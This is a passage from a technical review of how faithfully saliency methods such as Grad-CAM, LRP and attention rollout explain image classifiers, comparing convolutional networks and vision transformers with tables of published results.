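Here a is the feature vector, $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class k, and $t_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Plain gradient descent therefore doesn't change the average weight vector, so a large shared Δw can't build up, although some other optimisers can create one. Rao and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM localised well at the last layer of ordinary networks, which usually learn with cross-entropy. Grad-CAM's score of 16% may therefore depend on details of how Gairola and colleagues trained the layer. A simple check would be to subtract the average weight vector from every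 class's weights before making the maps. This subtraction leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

The benefit was less consistent when the earlier layers were trained without labels. LRP's localisation score rose greatly on such networks, for example from 52% to 92% with the self-supervised method DINO, but Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient improved consistently only on B-cos networks. When Gairola and colleagues tested the explanations by deleting pixels instead of measuring localisation, LRP was the only method that improved consistently on ordinary networks. The evidence for higher fidelity is therefore weaker than it appears from the localisation scores.

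They also tried replacing the single final layer with two or three. With DINO features, a three-layer B-cos head raised accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1% and localisation with Integrated Gradients from 70% to 89%. Adding ordinary layers instead of B-cos ones also raised accuracy, but often lowered localisation on ImageNet.

### Adversarial training

An adversarial attack makes tiny changes to an image to fool a classifier. Adversarial training defends against this by searching for the most damaging small change δ to each training image and training the network on the altered image:

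$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

The condition under the maximum means that the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε. Networks trained against this attacker usually have much cleaner saliency maps, with a few strong pixels and weak values elsewhere.

A linear classifier with score w·x shows why. The worst attack moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction hurts most, and together these moves change the score by

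$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} w \cdot \delta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Training against an attack that limits the change to each pixel penalises the sum of the absolute weights. If two pixels carry the same information but one is slightly more reliable, the solution with the lowest loss puts all the weight on that one. Training against an attack that limits the total squared change instead penalises the square root of the sum of squared weights, which favours sharing the weight between the two pixels.

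Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended this reasoning to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They proved that, as the data and the network grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, a close variant of adversarial training selects from the best possible classifiers one that keeps a combination of two quantities small: the average sum of absolute gradient values and a measure of the network's complexity. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but it agrees with their measurements on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, where gradients became smaller and sparser as the attacks in training got stronger.

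Smaller gradients alone could produce some of that result, because one of their measures counts how many gradient values fall below a fixed threshold. Dividing every logit by ten would improve the score on that measure without changing the pattern of the map. Lunk and colleagues also measured Hoyer sparsity, which this rescaling doesn't affect, and it rose too. It didn't rise when they trained against attacks with a limit on the total squared change, which is what the linear example would suggest.

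A sparse map can still be wrong, so sparsity doesn't establish fidelity. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) tested fidelity with ROAD, a deletion test that fills in the deleted pixels from their neighbours and records how accuracy falls. It compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added block that blurs feature maps early in the network. ImageNette is a set of ten easy ImageNet classes.

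| | Standard | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ROAD, saliency map | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, ROAD, Integrated Gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette, accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| ImageNette, ROAD, saliency map | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| ImageNette, ROAD, Integrated Gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

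Integrated Gradients improved on both datasets, while the plain saliency map improved little without blurring. On a third dataset, of small pictures of clothing, adversarial training slightly lowered both scores. As in other deletion tests that compare networks, a network that is more sensitive to missing pixels gets a higher ROAD score whatever its maps show. Deleting random pixels from each network's input images would show how much of the difference comes from the maps.

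Bhusal and colleagues also found a drawback. Adversarial training made the maps steadier when they added noise to the image, but the maps changed more relative to the change in the logits. For saliency maps on CIFAR-10, the ratio of map change to logit change rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. They interpret this as a loss of stability, but it may be partly because adversarial training makes the logits change less, which shrinks the ratio's denominator.

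They also showed saliency maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement with "I trust the model's classification" was 2.02 for standard training, 3.08 for adversarial training and 3.14 with blurring. The two groups of networks that the students trusted more were about ten points less accurate on both datasets in the study, so cleaner maps can make people trust a worse classifier.

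### Does higher fidelity have to cost accuracy?

Hesse and colleagues plotted the accuracy of each network they tested against the best IDSDS that any method achieved on it. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, and they present this as empirical confirmation of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They don't give a correlation coefficient. The table shows the networks that they or others modified for better explanations, with the ordinary ResNet-50 for comparison:

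| Network | Original accuracy | After fine-tuning | Points lost, most damaging patch missing | Best IDSDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.12% | 76.92% | 23.0 | 0.255 |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 75.81% | 75.14% | 25.8 | higher (plot only) |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.88% | 75.81% | 37.6 | 0.314 |
| BagNet-33 | 64.21% | 68.37% | 13.2 | 0.797 |

The pattern across networks doesn't prove that a trade-off is necessary. There are only about a dozen networks, and many are ResNets, so they are not independent evidence. BagNet-33 strongly influences the trend because it has by far the highest IDSDS and the lowest accuracy, and the test suits its design. The B-cos version of ResNet-50 has a clearly higher IDSDS than the ordinary version, although their original accuracies differ by only 0.24 points.

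Accuracy depends on training as well as design. The newer ResNet-50 weights are 4.8 points more accurate than the older ones. BagNet-33 gained 4.2 points from fine-tuning, more than any other network in the test, so its original 64.21% understates the accuracy this design can reach. A plot with one set of weights for each network can't separate the effects of training and design.

Most of the networks in the plot also come from researchers who were trying only to maximise accuracy, so their results show the fidelity that arises when nobody is aiming for it, not the highest fidelity possible at a given accuracy. BagNet-33 is limited because its windows are too small to capture how distant parts fit together, which is what distinguishes some classes. B-cos networks don't have this restriction. Measuring IDSDS on a network before and after B-cosification, with an ordinary copy given the same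 extra training as a control, would be a more direct test of whether higher fidelity lowers accuracy.

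## Do equally accurate networks give the same explanations?

Accuracy only counts correct answers, so two networks can be equally accurate while relying on different parts of an image. Their attribution maps may then differ, but different maps don't prove that the networks work differently. There are three possible causes:

- **Different evidence.** One network relies on a dog's ears and the other on its nose, and each map shows this correctly.
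- **A misleading method.** Both networks rely on the ears, but the explanation method fails on one of the architectures.
- **The shape of the maps.** Both maps point to the ears, but one is coarse and the other fine, so a measure such as overlap with the ears gives them different scores.

Looking at the maps can't separate these causes, but some experiments can:

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that supports it |
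|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | Delete the same regions for both networks and compare the drops in the logit | The networks depend on different regions |
| A misleading method | Compare each map with the drops on its own network | One map disagrees with its own network |
| The shape of the maps | Give both maps the same resolution and contrast, then score them again | The gap shrinks or disappears |

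The experiment for different evidence is especially useful because it needs no attribution method. Most published comparisons skip it and compare only the maps.

### Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and VGG-16

When Hesse and colleagues checked the effect of fine-tuning, they found that the Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 differ by 0.193 on average. Each network's maps differ far less from those of its own fine-tuned copy, by 0.047 for ResNet-50 and 0.039 for VGG-16. This comparison doesn't explain why the two architectures differ.

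All three causes could contribute. ResNet-50 is more accurate than VGG-16 (76.12% against 71.59%), and the two networks give the correct class different probabilities, so they probably use somewhat different evidence. Apart from its final ReLU, Grad-CAM is exact for ResNet-50's head but not for VGG-16's. The maps also start from grids of different sizes, 7×7 cells for ResNet-50 and 14×14 for VGG-16, so they would differ in detail even if both networks relied on the same object.

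A fine-tuned copy is also a very weak control, because it starts from the same weights. Two ResNet-50s trained from different random weights would show how much maps vary when the architecture stays the same. A more direct test, which doesn't use Grad-CAM, would be to correlate the logit drops recorded for IDSDS between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on the same images. This would show how much the evidence they use differs.

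### Which patches are enough?

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) compared how networks combine parts of an image. The networks included several vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and mix information between them by attention, using weights computed separately for each image.

Their first test divides the image into a 7×7 grid and searches for minimal sufficient explanations. Each one is a set of patches N that keeps at least 90% of the class probability when the rest of the image is blurred, while no smaller set within it does:

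$$f_c(N) \geq 0.9\, f_c(I), \qquad f_c(n) < 0.9\, f_c(I) \ \text{ for every } n \subsetneq N$$

Here f_c(I) is the probability of the predicted class c for the full image I. An image can have many such sets. The test then removes patches from each set one at a time and counts the smaller sets, called sub-explanations, that keep at least 50% of the original probability.

Suppose an ear, an eye and a nose form a minimal set for two networks. If any one of them is removed, network A keeps 75% of its original probability and network B keeps 30%. If a single patch is too little for either network, A has three sub-explanations, one for each pair of patches, and B has none. Jiang and colleagues call behaviour like A's compositional because the network builds up its confidence from many parts. They call a network disjunctive if any of several small sets of patches is enough for it.

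The table shows averages over 5,000 ImageNet images. Distillation means training a network to imitate another one, here a convolutional network.

| Network | Accuracy | Minimal sets per image | Patches per set | Sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 74.5% | 6.93 | 7.17 | 330 |
| ResNet-50, older training | 76.1% | 6.76 | 7.28 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training (C2) | 80.0% | 11.01 | 5.94 | 569 |
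| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 10.28 | 6.14 | 5,360 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 79.9% | 8.95 | 7.72 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 81.2% | 10.22 | 5.77 | 468 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 81.2% | 8.90 | 8.01 | 7,268 |

Swin-T and the distilled DeiT-S are equally accurate, but Swin-T has about 16 times as many sub-explanations. The convolutional network and transformer closest in accuracy are a ResNet-50 (79.73%) and a DeiT-S (79.72%), which Jiang and colleagues trained themselves with three random seeds each. The ResNet-50 had 214 sub-explanations on average, and the DeiT-S had 3,731. The standard deviations between seeds were 68 and 1,257, so chance differences in training don't explain the gap.

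ConvNeXt doesn't fit either group. It is a convolutional network with many small minimal sets, like the newer ResNets, but it has thousands of sub-explanations, like an undistilled transformer. Whether a network uses convolution or attention therefore can't determine the number of sub-explanations.

The counts exaggerate the contrast. A set of eight patches has 254 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of six has only 62, so images with large minimal sets can dominate an average. The results also depend on how the patches are hidden. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the hidden patches with zeros instead of blurring them, Swin-T's count fell from 7,268 sub-explanations to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while the older ResNet-50's fell only from 297 to 234. Swin-T's minimal sets also became smaller than ResNet-50's (6.99 patches against 7.65), the reverse of the order found with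 blurring. Swin-T and ConvNeXt still have higher counts than ResNet-50, but the claim that transformers need more patches is less secure.

### Normalisation changes how networks combine patches

Jiang and colleagues then changed ConvNeXt and Swin-T one feature at a time. To reduce the receptive fields, they used 3×3 filters in ConvNeXt and smaller attention windows in the first two stages of Swin-T. They also replaced layer normalisation, which both networks normally use, with group or batch normalisation. Unlike batch normalisation, layer and group normalisation compute statistics across several channels of the same image.

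| Version | ConvNeXt-T accuracy | ConvNeXt-T sub-explanations | Swin-T accuracy | Swin-T sub-explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.1% | 5,360 | 81.2% | 7,268 |
| Smaller receptive field, layer normalisation | 81.3% | 3,090 | 81.1% | 4,276 |
| Smaller receptive field, group normalisation | 82.0% | 7,477 | 81.1% | 7,039 |
| Smaller receptive field, batch normalisation | 80.8% | 673 | 80.6% | 943 |

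Smaller receptive fields lowered the count by about 40%. Switching from layer to batch normalisation lowered it by a further 78% in both networks, but accuracy fell by only half a point. The size of the minimal sets can't explain this drop. In ConvNeXt, both versions had 9.31 sets per image, with 6.56 patches per set under layer normalisation and 6.50 under batch normalisation.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few strongly active channels dominate the prediction, so losing one important feature does more damage. Consistent with this, they found that the strongest channels in the last block stand out much more with batch normalisation. They describe the effect of batch normalisation as a preference that develops in training rather than a limit on what the network can compute. Distillation also affects the count, reducing DeiT-S's from 2,408 to 468.

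The counts also depend on how confident the networks are. In the earlier example, where two networks differ only in the size of their logits, the more confident one keeps 88% of its probability after the deletion and the other keeps 77%. With a threshold of 80%, only the more confident network would have a sub-explanation. Batch normalisation might change the size of the logits as well as the way the network combines patches. Repeating the count after adjusting the networks to similar confidence would show how much of the drop in the counts remains.

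These results don't directly show which network's maps are more faithful. A compositional network behaves more like a sum of its parts, so the effects of deleting patches should be easier to predict, and removing batch normalisation from ResNet-50 did raise IDSDS. Yet the transformer ViT-B/16 uses layer normalisation and has lower IDSDS values than ResNet-50. For a disjunctive network, a single map can't show which patches are needed together and which are alternatives. Two equally accurate networks may therefore need different kinds of explanation as well as different maps.

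### Testing one network's map on another

Jiang and colleagues' other test, cross-testing, makes a map for one network and runs the insertion test with it on another. If both networks use the same regions, the map should work on both. To allow for differences in confidence, they rescale the insertion score s using the network's average confidence on intact images, t, and on fully blurred images, b:

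$$\bar{s} = \frac{s-b}{t-b}$$

They made the maps with iGOS++, a method that searches for a small region with a large effect on the network's confidence. Each column below shows the network that supplied the map, and each row the network that received the partly revealed images:

| Tested on | VGG-19's map | ResNet-50's map | ConvNeXt-T's map | Swin-T's map | DeiT-S's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
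| VGG-19 | 0.944 | 0.863 | 0.651 | 0.715 | 0.699 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.880 | 0.926 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.758 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.823 | 0.821 | 0.947 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| Swin-T | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.749 | 0.943 | 0.788 |
| DeiT-S | 0.853 | 0.854 | 0.789 | 0.848 | 1.008 |

Every network scores highest on its own map. This is weak evidence that the networks use different features, because iGOS++ optimises each map for its own network using much the same kind of test as the one that produces the scores. Scores on other networks' maps are more informative. ConvNeXt-T scores fairly well on VGG-19's map (0.823), but VGG-19 scores badly on ConvNeXt-T's map (0.651). Jiang and colleagues infer that older convolutional networks use a narrower set of features, most of which newer networks also use.

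The older networks may cope worse with partly blurred images because their training data was less varied. The rescaling corrects for a network's confidence at the two ends of the test, but not for how it reacts in between. Still, distillation makes a transformer's maps more useful to ResNet-50. Maps from the distilled DeiT-S score 0.844, while those from the ordinary DeiT-S score 0.758. ResNet-50 is the test network in both cases, so its sensitivity to blur can't easily explain the difference.

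Cross-testing can also expose a failure of the explanation method. Jiang and colleagues repeated it with Score-CAM, which weights feature maps by their effect on the class score instead of using gradients. The table compares each network's own map with the one made for VGG-19:

| Tested on | Insertion, own map | Insertion, VGG-19's map | Deletion, own map | Deletion, VGG-19's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
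| ConvNeXt-T | 0.632 | 0.752 | 0.412 | 0.298 |
| LeViT-256 (distilled transformer) | 0.781 | 0.844 | 0.433 | 0.320 |
| Swin-T | 0.679 | 0.706 | 0.297 | 0.310 |
| DeiT-S | 0.664 | 0.758 | 0.244 | 0.261 |

(Higher insertion and lower deletion scores are better.)

On ConvNeXt-T and LeViT-256, a map made for a different network scores better on both insertion and deletion than the network's own Score-CAM map. This can't be explained by the networks using different evidence, because a correct map of ConvNeXt-T should predict ConvNeXt-T's behaviour at least as well as a map of VGG-19 does. Score-CAM's maps of these two networks are therefore probably wrong. On Swin-T and DeiT-S, VGG-19's map scores better on insertion but slightly worse on deletion. The map's shape could explain this, since insertion may favour solid regions over scattered ones.

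### When an expert has marked the lesion

Explanations seem easier to check on medical images, because a radiologist can outline the diseased area. Three studies have compared architectures on such images, but none reports measuring fidelity.

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) tested Grad-CAM on lung CT scans with ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet-B0 and a ViT. Their accuracies were not matched and ranged from 83% to 89%. The paper defines a localisation score, a deletion-based fidelity score and a measure of consistency between training runs, but reports no values for them. Panboonyuen judged the maps only by eye, using ten example images.

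The paper's abstract also seems to conflict with its results. The abstract states that fidelity drops significantly for the ViT, while the results describe the ViT's maps as the most precise at marking malignant areas. Both could be true, since a map can fall on a tumour without reflecting what the network used, but the paper reports no test that would establish this. The paper also finds that DenseNet-161 often highlights the edge of the image, which may indicate a shortcut. A simple way to check would be to blank the edges and measure the change in the class score.

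Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (2023), in *Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*, had earlier compared nine networks on chest X-rays. The task was to detect pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. They rescaled each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted its average value outside the expert's outline from its average value inside:

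| Network | Accuracy | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 0.186 |
| VGG-19 | 83.2% | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.6% | 0.162 |
| ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 0.133 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 0.142 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.6% | 0.183 |
| ViT, small | 85.8% | 0.052 |
| ViT, base | 86.2% | 0.081 |
| ViT, large | 84.4% | 0.051 |

Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equally good localisation. Qiu and colleagues didn't set out to match accuracies, but some pairs of networks in their study have similar accuracy. VGG-16 and the large ViT differ by only 0.7 points in accuracy, yet VGG-16's localisation score is more than three times as high. ResNet-101 also has a significantly higher localisation score than ResNet-34, although their accuracy is almost the same.

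It is harder to establish why the ViTs' maps are more spread out. The cause could be how these networks work or a problem with adapting Grad-CAM to them. The score also depends on the contrast between the lesion and the rest of the map. A map with a value of 1 on the lesion and 0 elsewhere scores 1, while a map with 1 on the lesion and 0.6 elsewhere scores 0.4, even though both give the lesion the highest value. Converting the maps' values to ranks before comparing them would remove this effect.

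Because the ResNets have a pooled head, Grad-CAM correctly shows which grid positions raised the score if Qiu and colleagues applied it to the output of the last block. ResNet-101 often produced two bright areas, so features at both probably supported the diagnosis. But its receptive fields are wider than the whole X-ray, so the pixels that produced those features may lie outside the bright areas.

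In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten kinds of finding. They tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Integrated Gradients on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and the other four only on DenseNet-121. Each classifier was an ensemble of 30 networks. Two radiologists outlined the findings, and three others marked the same images to provide a human benchmark.

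Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121 generally localised best, but its overlap with the outlines was about a quarter lower than the benchmark radiologists'. Saporta and colleagues didn't match the architectures for accuracy, but they restricted this comparison to images where the classifier had correctly detected the finding, so its missed diagnoses didn't lower the map's score.

Good classification still didn't ensure good localisation. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the classifier's AUROC was 0.969, meaning it ranked a random image with a device above a random image without one 96.9% of the time. But the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. This suggests that Grad-CAM's coarse grid is part of the problem, since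 a few large cells can't trace a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the network or the saliency method causes poor localisation.

*MedicalPatchNet* uses the same expert outlines to compare a self-explaining network's own maps with Grad-CAM maps of EfficientNet-B0. The two sets of maps differ in both network and explanation method, so either could cause a difference in overlap with the outlines.

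### What a map off the lesion proves

A map that misses the lesion may still be correct, because the network may have detected something else, such as a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A map on the lesion doesn't prove that the explanation method works, either. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection* cautions that even an anatomically plausible map among its own Grad-CAM results may reflect normal anatomy or an image artefact that happens to correlate with the label.

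The cause becomes clearer after deleting the lesion and the highlighted area separately:

| | Deleting the highlighted area lowers the score | Deleting the highlighted area has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Deleting the lesion lowers the score** | The network uses both, and the map is incomplete | The map probably misreports the network |
| **Deleting the lesion has little effect** | The network relies on something else, and the map is right about it | Neither area is necessary by itself |

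The replacement has to look like ordinary tissue, or the edit itself may change the network's output. Deleting an equally large area elsewhere in the image is a control for this. Fine-tuning the network, as is done for IDSDS, would also reduce the problem, but the results would then apply to the fine-tuned network rather than the original.

If neither deletion has much effect, the map may still be right. A disjunctive network can recognise the disease from either the lesion or the drain, so removing only one of them changes little. If the score falls sharply when both are deleted, either area was enough for the diagnosis, and a map that highlights only the drain shows one of the two areas the network can use.

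## What changes when Grad-CAM is applied to a vision transformer?

In Qiu and colleagues' comparison on chest X-rays, Grad-CAM maps were much more spread out for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. One possible reason is that Grad-CAM needs feature maps that lead directly to the class score, while a standard vision transformer computes the score from a single list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any position in the image. Researchers therefore have to adapt the method, and different adaptations can produce very different heatmaps.

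### The class token

ViT-B/16, a common ViT, cuts a 224×224 photograph into a 14×14 grid of patches, each 16 pixels wide. It turns every patch into a token, a list of 768 numbers, and adds information about the patch's position. It also adds a class token, which starts out the same for every image. The 197 tokens pass through 12 blocks, and a fully connected layer then computes the logits from the class token alone.

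Information moves between tokens only by attention. Each token i gives every token j a weight $a_{ij}$ and receives the weighted sum

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token j. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Each block has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights. The code in MMPretrain's *vision transformer*, part of a software toolkit for image classifiers, shows the order of steps in a block. The block normalises the tokens, applies attention and adds the result to its input. It then normalises again and adds the output of a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

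### Why the last patch tokens have no gradient

In ResNet-50, average pooling sends the gradient to all 49 positions of the last feature maps. In a ViT, let $z_i$ be the token for patch i after the last block and $z_{\text{cls}}$ the class token. Then

$$y^c = w_c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_{\text{cls}}) + b_c, \qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_i} = 0 \ \text{ for every patch } i$$

where LN is layer normalisation. The patch tokens come out of the last block, but no later step uses them. Cheng (2025) notes that training leaves these tokens untrained for the same reason. If Grad-CAM averages their gradients, every weight is zero and the map is blank.

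MMPretrain's *cam visualization* warns against choosing the output of the last block. For a ViT, it suggests the first normalisation layer inside that block. The patch tokens can still affect the class token at that point because the last attention step comes after it.

The software then removes the class token and arranges the others in a grid. For a model with 145 tokens, *XAI Recipes for the HuggingFace Image Classification Models* reshapes the remaining 144 into a 12×12 image. The rest of the calculation resembles ordinary Grad-CAM, with the numbers in each token used as channels.

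### Averaging discards the attention

Moving to an earlier point fixes the blank map but creates another problem, because the gradient at the first normalisation layer differs from patch to patch. It depends on how much the class token attends to each patch.

Take a single attention head and two patches, an ear and some grass, that both contain a certain feature with value 1. The class token gives the ear a weight of 0.8 and the grass 0.2, and each unit of the feature that reaches the class token raises the score by 1. If the attention weights stay fixed, the results are:

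| | Ear | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the score | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Gradient | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to 0.5 and applies the average to both patches, so the map no longer shows which patch the class token attended to. Grad-CAM makes the same error with a head that weights positions differently. HiResCAM would give the correct 0.8 and 0.2 here. In a real ViT, the features also change the attention weights, so even HiResCAM is an approximation.

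A token's position in the grid is also a less reliable guide to the part of the image it represents than a cell's position in a convolutional network, where each cell responds most strongly to the pixels near its centre. Attention has no built-in preference for nearby patches and can combine information from distant ones even in the first block. Residual connections help a token keep information about its own patch, but they don't guarantee that it still mainly represents that patch several blocks later.

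### One name for more than a hundred maps

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the adaptations by which of six points in a block they take the "feature maps" from. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the gradient argument above to each of these points in the last block.

| Point | What it contains | Gradient for the patches, last block |
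|---|---|---|
| First normalisation | tokens before attention | yes |
| Attention weights | how much each token draws on the others | only in the class token's row |
| Head outputs | each token's weighted sum | none |
| Second normalisation | tokens after attention | none |
| Feed-forward output | tokens after the feed-forward network | none |
| Block output | tokens after the second addition | none |

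A researcher also has to choose a block, decide how to combine the attention heads, and pick the gradient that supplies the weights. One option is the average gradient of the patch tokens. Another is the gradient of the class token. After the last block, this gradient isn't zero, so using it avoids a blank map, but the patch tokens can no longer affect the score. The map then shows how well each patch token matches the direction in which moving the class token would raise the score. It may resemble the object, but it doesn't measure what the patches contributed.

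Wall and colleagues used ViT-B/16 to make 156 maps of one photograph of a terrier: 144 from combining twelve blocks, six points and two kinds of weighting, and 12 from the raw attention of each block. Some maps highlighted the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Maps from the middle blocks often looked more plausible than those from the last. With so many options, a researcher can easily choose the map that looks most plausible, even if it doesn't faithfully reflect how the model classified the image.

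### What 175 papers reported

Wall and colleagues then checked how published papers describe these choices. In April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers. They kept about 550 that were available from the open-access site for major computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings or the journal *IEEE Access*. After screening these by hand and adding earlier work that some of them relied on, they had 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to a ViT or a similar network.

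| What the paper offers as the basis for its method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only Grad-CAM or variants designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Its own account of the adaptation, or a clear reference to one | 26 | 15% |
| A reference to an adaptation, without stating that it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the code library pytorch-grad-cam | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Of the 175 papers, 149 (85%) neither explain their adaptation nor clearly adopt one that another paper explains. Some of these may still be repeatable, because a paper may name its layer in passing or publish its code. Even among the 13 papers that introduced their own adaptation, five didn't identify the exact point in the network where they applied it.

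The audit covers only certain venues, and it measures how well papers describe their maps, not whether the maps are faithful. Its most useful result for comparing architectures is that two papers can both report "Grad-CAM on a ViT" but use different calculations, so a difference between their maps may have nothing to do with the networks. Most of the papers (77%) used the maps only as illustrations, but 17 used them for quantitative analysis, where an unclear method does more harm.

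### Attention rollout

Other methods use the attention weights instead of treating tokens as feature maps. The simplest displays the class token's attention in the last block. This ignores earlier blocks, which mix information between tokens, so the token at the position of an animal's ear may also contain information about the surrounding grass by the last block.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced attention rollout, which combines the attention of all the blocks. For each block l, it averages the attention matrices of the heads into one matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$ and mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection:

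$$R^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar A^{(l)} + I\big)\,R^{(l-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

The class token's row of the final matrix gives the map.

Suppose a network has two blocks. In the first, the ear token attends only to the grass, and the class token attends only to itself. In the second, the class token attends only to the ear. A map of the last block's attention therefore highlights only the ear. Rollout treats each token's output from a block as half the token itself and half what it attends to. The ear token is then half ear and half grass after the first block, so the class token's final weights are 0.25 for each patch and 0.5 for itself.

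Rollout makes several strong assumptions:

- All heads matter equally.
- Attention and the residual connection contribute equally in every block.
- Tokens combine linearly in proportion to attention, an assumption that *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) also points out.
- The feed-forward networks, and the vectors that attention carries, make no difference.

The last assumption leaves out most of the network, since the feed-forward networks in a standard ViT have about two thirds of each block's weights. Mehri (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, cites recent doubts about using raw attention as an explanation, on the grounds that self-attention is only a small part of a block. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the tokens change.

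Rollout also produces the same map for every class, because its formula leaves out the final-layer weights that distinguish "dog" from "cat". Attention weights are never negative, so the map can't show evidence against a class. In the original tests, which used language models, rollout still matched the effect of blanking out inputs more closely than raw attention did.

### Relevance propagation for transformers

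*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) makes the map specific to a class. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to assign relevance R to every entry of each attention matrix, and multiplies this by the gradient of the class score with respect to the same entry. It then sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar A^{(l)} = I + \operatorname{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^{(l)}_h \odot R^{(l)}_h\big)^+$$

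Multiplying these matrices across the blocks, much as in rollout, gives the final map. If a head attends to the grass but this lowers the "dog" score, that head adds nothing to the grass's relevance. The gradient for the chosen class is used at every block, so the class's influence can't fade as it does under the relevance rules that Sixt and colleagues criticised. But the method still assumes that the local gradient is a good guide to each entry's contribution. It also discards negative evidence at every block, whereas Grad-CAM does so only once, at the end.

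Comparing the paper's method with Grad-CAM required choosing one adaptation, which treats the class token's attention in the last block as the feature map. According to Wall and colleagues, the paper presents this as the best adaptation found, without a formal justification. Outperforming this baseline therefore doesn't establish an advantage over every version of Grad-CAM for ViTs.

Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformers. Rollout and a newer relevance method, AttnLRP, worked only on ViT-B/16, because the other six have no attention matrix that links a class token to every patch.

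### The native readout hypothesis

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, propose a "native readout" hypothesis for matching explanation methods to networks. It holds that a method's fidelity is limited by how far it departs from the way the network itself reaches a decision. They consider rollout close, because it reads the attention that carries information to the class token, and Grad-CAM more distant, because it reconstructs importance from gradients.

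They tested this on wafer maps, which show the chips on a silicon disc that passed or failed inspection. The dataset has 172,950 maps, each labelled with one of eight defect patterns or as having no defect. They trained four kinds of network from scratch on 64×64-pixel versions of the maps, three times each. They used rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for DenseNet121, Swin-Tiny and a ResNet-18 with added attention modules (CBAM).

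Swin-Tiny was included to test whether the results depend on a network being a transformer or on how it reads out its decision. It is a transformer, but its attention works within small windows, it shrinks its grid in stages, and its head averages the final grid instead of using a class token. It should behave like ViT-Tiny if being a transformer is what matters, or like the convolutional networks if the readout matters.

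The deletion score is the average probability of the predicted class as parts of the image are gradually replaced with zeros, so lower is better. The first column of scores covers 594 images over three training runs, and the other columns cover 198 images and one run. The black-box method RISE served as a control.

| Network and method | Three runs | One run | Random order | RISE | Blur instead of zeros |
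|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ResNet-18 with CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.495 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.525 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

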